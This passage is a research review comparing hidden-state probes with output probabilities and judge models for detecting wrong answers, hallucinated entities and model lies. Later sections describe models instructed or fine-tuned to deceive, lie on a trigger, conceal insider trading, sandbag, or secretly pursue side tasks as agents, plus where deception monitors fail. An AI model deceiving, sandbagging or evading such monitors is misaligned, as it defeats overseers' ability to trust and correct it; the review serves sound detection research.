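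- **Absent:** both score poorly, so there is no verdict that a linear probe could recover.

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated. Its logit margin achieves 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing when predicting whether an answer is correct. The remaining 17% comes from information in the hidden states that the logit margin doesn't capture, and this part almost disappears in larger models.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
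|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers look worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem too.

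A lead of 0.010 can still matter when errors are rare. The 4B model answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of them. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would fix about 52 errors and introduce about 30.

The small model's one-word answer did not reveal its verdict, but a reader who also had the premises and conclusion could work it out. Villuri and colleagues' text baselines did this poorly, with word overlap scoring 0.759 and a general-purpose text encoder 0.642. Qwen3-4B, in the same table, did much better when given the same text and question. Its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.964 for the probe on the small model, and its written answers were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the probe. A slightly larger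 judge model would therefore have made the small model's hidden states unnecessary.

A maze task shows that the method does not always find hidden verdicts. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not reveal whether it is right, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin scored 0.538 and the probe scored 0.581, so the signal was nearly absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704.

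That last pair qualifies the paper's main message that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits. On the short paths, the margin had less than half of the probe's lead over guessing. The margin seems to catch up with the probe where a model is good at the task, and to lag where it has only partly worked out the answer. (A script that adds up the moves would score 1.0 on every path, so none of this is hidden from the text.)

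Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) find the same kind of threshold problem in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, but the probe keeps a much larger advantage after correction. They gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answer was true, false or unknown, and scored each answer by the total log-probability of its text, including a closing tag. By that score, the 9B model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, and its accuracy was 33%. They then added separate constants to the scores for "true" and "false" so that the three answers came up about equally often. This used no labels and raised accuracy to 60%, compared with 83% for a probe.

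The 23-point gap is much larger than the one at 8B in Villuri and colleagues' data. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Yan and colleagues found that summing log-probabilities over the whole answer lost information that the logits for the first word still had. The probe was also trained on labelled examples. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that log-probabilities always recover nearly everything a probe finds.

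A single margin also uses very little of the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images whether a picture contained a given object, then tried to predict other facts about the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two highest logits predicted the object's size with 56% balanced accuracy, the 70 or so highest with 81%, and the hidden states with 89%. A baseline that uses more of the logits might therefore close some of the gaps that researchers attribute to hidden states.

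Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic English tasks with one-word answers. A longer answer has no single margin to measure, and its visible text contains more information about whether it is correct.

### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* covers an intermediate case, in which the model has begun to reason but has not yet answered. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Given some facts and rules, the model had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

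Kirin first let the probe read everything before the line with the final answer, and hidden states raised AUROC by 0.111 over a baseline of length and log-probabilities. But a later check found that 56% of the answers in one sample had already stated the right conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore cut each answer after 48 tokens and kept only those that had not yet stated a conclusion. The log-probabilities of those tokens scored 0.515, and the hidden states scored 0.758.

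Kirin then tested three text classifiers on the same prompts and tokens. A word-count classifier scored 0.641, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.552. DeBERTa-v3-large, an older text-classification model, scored 0.770 after fine-tuning, level with the probe. With only the two weaker classifiers for comparison, the hidden states would have seemed to have an advantage of about 0.12. The tie with DeBERTa is fragile, though. Some responses give more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded the first instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose slightly. Only 45 of the 412 test responses were wrong, so large swings are unsurprising.

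Difficulty explained much of the remaining gain. On a second set of 1,164 questions, hidden states added 0.153 to log-probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question, so the gain over a practical baseline may be somewhat larger.

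To remove the effect of question difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while log-probabilities and question features did so in 52%. This is good evidence that the early hidden states reflect more than how hard the question is. The visible words also reflect more than difficulty, since the word-count classifier picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs and DeBERTa in 72%.

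All of these detectors may be responding to how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of the pairs in the full set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. The effect also did not clearly appear on a sister model, where the same test gave 57%, or on school mathematics problems, where it gave 53%. Both intervals include chance. When Kirin had several finished answers to a question, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond how far those answers agreed.

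### Invented names and dates in long answers

One of the strongest published results for probes concerns long answers that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to mark each name, date, number and citation as supported or not. A probe scored each token as the model wrote it, and each marked item was given its highest token score.

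On Llama-3.3-70B, the abstract reports an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers. The 0.90 comes from a probe with LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to the model's layers, so the detector includes a fine-tuned copy of the model. An ordinary linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, scored 0.87. The table compares it with the best of three baselines: semantic entropy and two measures based on token probabilities.

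| Test set | 8B, best baseline | 8B, linear probe | 70B, best baseline | 70B, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe beats the baselines by a wide margin on long answers, but for the smaller model its lead disappears on short ones. The baselines may do worse on long answers for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge. To compute semantic entropy for long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before a name or date and had the model continue it ten times. A sentence that begins "She was born in" can continue with a year or a town, and both can be right, but semantic entropy counts them as disagreement.

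The baselines in the table don't check the text for errors, but one in the appendix does. Obeso and colleagues showed the model its own answer, picked out a sentence and asked whether it contained a hallucination. This scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the model for this task helped only marginally. They did not test a stronger judge model or train a separate text classifier.

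The fine-tuned baseline and the LoRA probe are the same model, both trained with adapters and given the same text, so neither has information that the other lacks. The gap between them must come from how they learn. The probe receives a label for every token, while the baseline has to reduce its assessment of a sentence to a yes or no.

Another experiment suggests that most of the signal can be found without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues applied each model's LoRA probe to answers written by the other four models. The scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own answers, and probes on larger models consistently did better. The small difference fits a result from Ashuach and colleagues, who found that before any answer was written, a model's own hidden states had at most a small advantage over another model's.

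The 0.19 advantage over semantic entropy is real, but it mostly measures how well a trained probe beats an untrained uncertainty score. The probe probably doesn't rely on crude shortcuts, since it scored about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other types of item. A linear probe is practical because it needs little extra computation. It reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, and it can flag an invented citation while the model is still writing.

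The probe score is not yet accurate enough to act on alone. Having Llama-3.3-70B stop answering whenever the score passed 0.5 raised the accuracy of the answers it gave on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 28% to 50%. But the model attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so it lost more than half of its right answers.

### Right answers that the model never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more facts than their outputs reveal. They used about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model mark them as right or wrong, and added the reference answer if it had not come up. Their measure of knowledge for one question is

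K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Three scores came from the output: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A fourth came from inside the model, using a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, in relative terms. If the best output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, for instance, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

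This design rules out two explanations that weaken other results. Each pair comes from a single question, so a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. K depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result, and the one-number correction that worked for Qwen3-0.6B would not change K.

The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the output scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible score based on output probabilities, but this comparison tests only three, all untrained. It also includes no method that reads the text. A classifier that saw only the candidate answers might learn that wrong ones tend to be longer or vaguer, and a larger model might identify the book's author correctly. The 40% is therefore the gap between hidden states and three specific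 scores based on output probabilities.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain this if each question had only a few different wrong answers, but 1,000 samples on hard questions probably produced many more. A format cue is harder to rule out, because these right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones came from the model. The same kind of difference in authorship revealed which answers were wrong in HaluEval.

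Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12% over taking the model's most likely answer. The probe is therefore useful for choosing answers, whatever it detects, but a judge model might be equally useful.

### Programs in a new language

Labels are cleaner for program code because a test suite decides whether an answer is right. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem. Each model was then given its own programs and produced a one-word verdict on whether each was correct. A detector could predict either whether the program passes its tests or whether the model's verdict is right.

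The output baseline was the probability of the model's one-word verdict. The table shows AUROCs for detectors trained on one of three programming languages and tested on the same language or a different one.

| Prediction | Model | Output, same language | Output, new language | Probe, same language | Probe, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | Qwen3-Coder | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
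| Program passes | gpt-oss | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Verdict is right | gpt-oss | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 |

The probe beats the output probability by 0.12 to 0.23 on a familiar language. On a new one, most of that lead disappears in three of the four rows, and for passing programs the remainder is not statistically significant on either model. The output probability's performance hardly changes, because almost nothing in it is fitted to the training data. The probe stays clearly ahead only on gpt-oss's verdicts, by 0.13, where the output probability was close to chance even on the familiar language.

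For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, a more selective probe worked better in a new language. Campos and colleagues first found a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Copying it from one run into another made the second run give the first run's answer. A probe on those six dimensions scored 0.728 in the new language, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Probes on random six-dimensional parts did no better than the ordinary probe, so the small size alone does not explain the gain. The method had no such advantage on gpt-oss, or for predicting whether programs pass.

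Transferring to a different benchmark was even harder. After training on competition problems, the ordinary probe scored 0.480 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts about practical library tasks, slightly worse than guessing and below the output probability's 0.552.

Campos and colleagues compare six methods, none of which is a text-only baseline, but one of their controls shows how much the problem description matters. They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe scored 0.891 at predicting which programs would pass, while the probe that used the finished program scored 0.886. When the task was to tell a passing program from a failing one for the same problem, their scores fell to 0.514 and 0.553 respectively. The probes mostly detected which problems the model tends to solve.

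On gpt-oss, by contrast, the probe that had seen the program scored 0.772 on pairs of programs for the same problem, compared with 0.524 for the one that had seen only the problem. Its score dropped to 0.609 in a new language. The hidden states do help separate good programs from bad ones, at least in a familiar language, but another model reading the same code might have found the same bugs.

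## Do lie detectors beat a model that reads the transcript?

Studies of lies compare probes with text readers, usually judge models, more often than studies of wrong answers do. Judges have done better in most of these comparisons, sometimes because the test suited them, but a few well-trained probes have slightly outperformed judges.

### The Apollo probe

Much of the recent work builds on a probe from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute later rebuilt it. In the rebuilt version, each training example pairs a system prompt (instructions that a model gets before the conversation) with a simple factual statement, supplied as the model's answer. Some prompts ask for honesty and others for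 deception. The researchers cut the last five words off each statement, which often removes the part that makes it true or false. They then train a classifier on one layer's hidden states for the last five remaining tokens.

The training label records which instruction the model was given, since the answers contain no other systematic difference. The probe learns to distinguish a model that has read a request to deceive from one that has read a request to be honest. That is useful if the request puts the model in the same state as real lying does, but a probe could also learn to recognise that deception has been mentioned.

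The detector scores a new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens. It flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that the detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that the probe separated deceptive from honest responses on Llama-3.3-70B with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A GPT-4o judge that read the transcripts did about as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the deception in their datasets is visible in the transcript or the chain of thought. They also found that the probe partly responds to scenarios about deception, even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. The probe therefore works on these datasets, but its high AUROCs don't show that it detects anything a reader would miss.

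One of the headline figures was also too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The detector judges each answer by its average token score, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary answers. With the threshold set on answer averages instead, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

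Pooling tokens across answers can make the threshold too low when answers differ in length. Suppose 95 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, 5 have 10 tokens each, and every token in the short answers scores higher than every token in the long ones. The short answers contain only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the 99th percentile falls within the long answers' scores. All five short answers exceed it, and the detector flags at least 5% of ordinary answers instead of 1%. Correcting the threshold does not affect the AUROCs.

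### The same probe against a judge on 32 models

Cooney and colleagues then compared their version of the probe with a judge on their own test set. They asked each of 32 open models trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, now with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying, for instance by instruction, pressure or role-play. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the whole transcript, including any chain of thought, but not the system prompt. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

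The other two detectors were the Did-You-Lie probe and the unrelated-questions classifier. The probe reads the hidden state where the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it lied. The classifier asks 50 yes/no questions unrelated to the conversation and uses the difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no" for each. The table shows balanced accuracy for selected models.

| Suspect model | Judge | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
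|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The judge beat the Apollo probe on 28 of the 32 models. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Gemma 3, where the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60. These older models don't write a chain of thought before they answer, which probably explains the judge's low scores. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, could very likely identify the false trivia answers, but a false answer alone may be an honest mistake, and a rating counted only if it marked a lie as nearly certain. A lower threshold might have raised these scores considerably. The judge could often read the reasoning models' decision to lie in their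 chain of thought, since nobody had told them to hide it. This also helped on the Institute's model organisms, whose reasoning mentions the secret they deny.

Cooney and colleagues also tried the unrelated questions with hidden states instead of output log-probabilities. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, perhaps because a classifier with thousands of inputs is harder to fit than one with 50.

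### Giving the judge the probe's score

Someone who already runs a judge needs to know whether a probe would improve it. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured this directly in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025):

boost = score(monitor with transcript and probe scores) − score(same monitor with transcript only)

Denamganaï measured the added value defined earlier, using a text monitor as the baseline. They describe the boost as weak, and as negative on the one dataset where the visible text is enough to show whether the model is telling the truth.

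A boost can be negative because a monitor may give a bad signal too much weight. Suppose a judge scores a lie at 0.8 and an honest answer at 0.3, while a probe scores them at 0.1 and 0.7. The judge alone ranks them correctly, but averaging the two scores gives 0.45 for the lie and 0.50 for the honest answer, which reverses the ranking. A combination trained on enough labelled examples would learn to ignore the probe here, but a monitor that is only given the probe's score may not.

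A probe that adds little to the judge may still be a good detector that catches mostly the same lies. Either way, it has little value for someone who already uses the judge.

### Seven kinds of lie

Many early tests used only one or two kinds of lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers seven kinds, with 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. It defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. The table draws on descriptions in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) and in later studies that use the data.

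| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model follows an instruction to deceive and misjudges a simple statement it otherwise gets right |
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Insider trading | A model acting as a trader conceals its use of an insider tip |
| Harm-pressure choice | On a hazardous multiple-choice question, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions |
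| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer |
| Soft trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a trigger appears |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender |

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge was the strongest detector overall but could not detect the lies in the knowledge-report dataset. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, much like Apollo's, had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in the knowledge reports.

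The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which read layer 20 of the model's 80, had an AUROC of 0.12 on the knowledge reports, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40, the AUROC rose to 0.936. But all 139 lies scored below the 1% threshold, which was fitted to ordinary conversation, so the new probe flagged none of them.

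The judge failed on this dataset, but a keyword rule does nearly as well as the hidden-state probe, which scored 0.936. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest responses do. A rule that flags every denial catches 90% of the lies with 7% false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.916. The judge could not use this shortcut because it rated each transcript without information about how the dataset was built, and "I don't know" is a plausible honest reply. The rule cannot tell a false denial from a true one, so it would be useless wherever both are common. The probe's score does not show that the probe would do better there.

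Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check Llama's answers in the harm-pressure choice data. The model's verdicts differed from 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lie labels. If every mismatch were a labelling error and the errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.77. The checking model can be wrong too, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the problem affects published results. Still, the possible labelling errors are a good reason to be cautious about low scores on this dataset, for both judges and probes.

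Probes did much better on the kind of lie they were trained on. Al Zami and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each of six datasets from Llama, five of them from *Liars' Bench*. These probes averaged 0.983 on held-out examples from their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five. They also built a direction without labelled lies, by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average hidden states. This direction averaged 0.899 on Llama's five datasets, against 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, it averaged 0.441, which is below chance. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they checked caught half of the lies on any model.

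### A small text reader on the same lies

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about hidden states. They trained small neural networks on the instructed-deception data, first with only the question and reply, then with a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then with hidden states from more and more layers. With the text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral Small to 0.91 on Gemma 3. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for missing access. Training on 3,000 transcripts without hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.90, while training on 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92.

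These gains are relative to a very weak text-only network. It had at most 30,000 parameters and received the text as compressed word counts, so unlike a judge model it could not check facts. It also was not given the system prompt, while the hidden states came from a model that presumably had received it. As Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have partly detected the instruction to lie.

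Its poor transfer to other lies fits that explanation. With the most data and all the hidden layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on kinds of lie not in the training data. On harm-pressure choice, the detector did best with log-probabilities alone and slightly worse when hidden states were added. Extra training data also tended to lower the transfer scores of the networks that used hidden states, which suggests these networks were learning details of one kind of lie.

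### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, the July 2026 lie-detection contest, let teams choose their own detection methods. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric organised it. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. EleutherAI, which was in first place for most of the month, published a detailed account. The models tested for lying came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and included versions that the organisers had fine-tuned to lie in different styles.

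Detectors in both tracks could question the suspect and use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but only those in the white-box track could read the suspect's hidden states and output probabilities. Detectors ran without an internet connection and had 30 minutes for each set of 400 transcripts. During the contest, the organisers scored entries on two datasets, Iris and Notus, whose contents they kept secret. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three model families.

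| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Baseline probe, averaged over the reply | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Baseline probe with a follow-up question | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Baseline Did-You-Lie probe | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI's black-box method | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
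| EleutherAI's white-box method | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge beats the probes overall only because of Iris, which it had nearly solved before any team entered. On Notus, the judge and the probes all performed close to chance. The overall averages therefore make the judge look more reliable than it was.

EleutherAI's biggest improvement came from using the same small judge differently. The judge first answers the question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out tone and hedges. Finally, it chooses between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped to cancel any preference for the first or second. This raised the mean AUROC by 0.168 over the baseline judge, without any access to the suspect's internals.

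Internal access added another 0.019, and hidden states probably contributed little of that. The white-box method shows the suspect its own conversation, presented as another model's, and asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest. It then compares the suspect's output probabilities for "no" and "yes". The method gives this signal the same weight as the judge's on every transcript, but it uses a linear probe on hidden states only when the transcript includes tool use and the judge found no claims to check. On Notus, internal access raised the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.932 for Qwen but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.905 for Nemotron.

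On the last day SAIN, a team from Groningen, passed EleutherAI on both leaderboards, scoring about 0.95 without access to model internals and 0.97 with it, again a gap of about 0.02. All these scores are probably somewhat inflated, because teams could submit every half hour and keep what worked on the same two datasets.

A stronger judge can matter more than access to a model's internals. In the first week, one team's black-box entry had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, better than every white-box entry at the time, but the organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o was 10 to 20 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini in most scenarios at detecting deceptive arguments about exam questions. They call probes competitive with such judges, but with a gap that large, a probe could beat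 GPT-4o-mini and lose clearly to GPT-4o.

### Probes that reverse direction

After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on 28 test sets covering factual lies, secrets, deliberate underperformance and other forms of deception. Each probe did very well on some sets and scored significantly below chance on at least one. One such low score in 28 tests could be luck, but EleutherAI also saw below-chance scores repeatedly during the contest, and the 0.12 on the knowledge reports in *Liars' Bench* is far too low to be luck.

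A probe's scores can reverse when it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. Suppose the training lies are confident false claims and the honest answers are more cautious. The probe may learn to flag confidence. If the test lies are denials like "I don't know" and the honest replies confidently give the answer, the probe will rate the honest replies as more deceptive. Flipping the sign of the scores would fix this on that dataset, but a user without labels cannot tell when to flip it.

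Probes looked better in the final round, on ten datasets that the teams had not seen. Al Zami and colleagues later scored their own detectors on the eight they could use. A simple probe trained on instruction pairs, at the suspect's middle layer, averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth among the 30 published entries. The detector they had chosen in advance averaged 0.657 and would have placed sixteenth. The winner of the white-box track did better than either by using the suspect's own judgement of its transcript, much as EleutherAI had.

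### Does the judge detect lies or false statements?

EleutherAI questions its own results because its prompt told the judge to call a reply deceptive "if ANY single claim is confidently stated yet false". This tests for falsehood, and a false claim is a lie only if the suspect knew better. A fact check is enough to catch many of the lies in the contest's development data, such as a fine-tuned Gemma model's claim that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta.

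The way researchers select examples can hide the difference between detecting lies and checking facts. Suppose a test set has 100 lies about well-known facts and 100 true answers. A perfect fact-checker has an AUROC of 1.0. Adding 100 honest mistakes to the negative cases lowers its AUROC to 0.75, because it gives them the same score as the lies. Test sets that keep only questions the tested model can answer leave out these mistakes, so a judge can do very well on such a test and still label an honest model's mistakes as lies.

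A judge can use its own knowledge when the suspect's reply contains no claim to check. EleutherAI picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges still separated the lies from the true replies better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions with the same result on that check, the judges' performance was not distinguishable from chance.

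Fact-checking works because language models learn from much of the same text. It should work less well when the suspect has knowledge that the judge lacks. A weak judge cannot check a new mathematical result or an unfamiliar chemical procedure, and may label a correct claim false. Fine-tuning can also give a suspect knowledge that no other model has, or remove knowledge that most models share. EleutherAI therefore expects fact-checking judges to get worse as suspects become more capable.

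Having the suspect model judge its own transcript avoids the difference in knowledge between judge and suspect, but it works only if the suspect answers honestly. In EleutherAI's tests, the method was highly effective for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for Gemma or Nemotron.

The labels in the contest and *Liars' Bench* also cover knowing falsehoods that are not attempts to mislead. In one response labelled a lie, the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. Any careful reader would catch this, and it would hardly fool a user. Descriptions of probes also blur the difference between lying and deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception detectors although they effectively train them to detect lies.

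### Monitoring an agent's actions

Fact-checking is also of limited use when a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files for a user, because an agent can mislead its user by leaving something out, without making a false claim. Probes might add more here, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence that they do.

They gave agents ordinary computing tasks and, in some runs, also told them to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answer "Yes" and then "No", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The competing judges read the agent's actions up to that step, without its reasoning or system prompt, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against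 0.977 for the best judge. On BashArena, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

Those leads are small, but the gap was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a judge based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The strict threshold matters more in practice, because a monitor that scores thousands of steps a day would raise too many false alarms at a looser one. The exact advantage is somewhat uncertain, since Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data.

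The probe also had an information advantage, because the agent's hidden states can reflect the instruction to pursue the side task, which the judges never saw. This cannot explain the whole result, because the steps before the agent began the side task counted as harmless, even though the agent had already read the instruction. Still, a judge that knew about the side task would have had a much easier job. Hollinsworth and colleagues relied on this when they had Claude Haiku 5.5 label which steps served the main task and which served the side task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse than the best open judges because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the comparison in effect left out some strong judges.

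A better argument for the probe in this setting is that it costs far less to run than a large model that reads every step. It was also at least as accurate as the action-only judges on most of the large agents.

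## Can a probe detect a lie when the text shows no sign of it?

Most of the lies so far left something for a reader to find, such as a false fact or a chain of thought that stated the plan. A probe has its best chance of adding something when the transcript would look the same whether or not the model was lying. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues for internal access on these grounds: a model that has a secret goal and always denies it may leave no evidence in its outputs. (FAR.AI is the research organisation behind the work of Hollinsworth and colleagues.)

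Lies that leave no sign in the text are also the hardest to test a probe on. A researcher who can't tell from the transcript that a model lied needs some other reason to label its statement a lie. If that reason is wrong, the probe's score is a poor measure of how well it detects lies.

### Deleting the evidence

The simplest test is to remove the evidence from transcripts that contain it and measure how much worse the probes perform. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies this test to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The system prompt or the chain of thought often reveals such behaviour. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

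Researchers testing judge models routinely hide the system prompt from the judge, as Cooney and colleagues did. They often take no similar precaution with probes, even though the hidden states a probe uses come from a model that has processed the prompt.

Filtering may not remove every clue, because a probe that skips an instruction can still detect the instruction's effect on the answer. Models that never received or wrote the revealing text make a cleaner test, and the researchers trained model organisms that show the behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered transcripts, so a third of its margin above chance remained. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89, so almost none of the margin remained.

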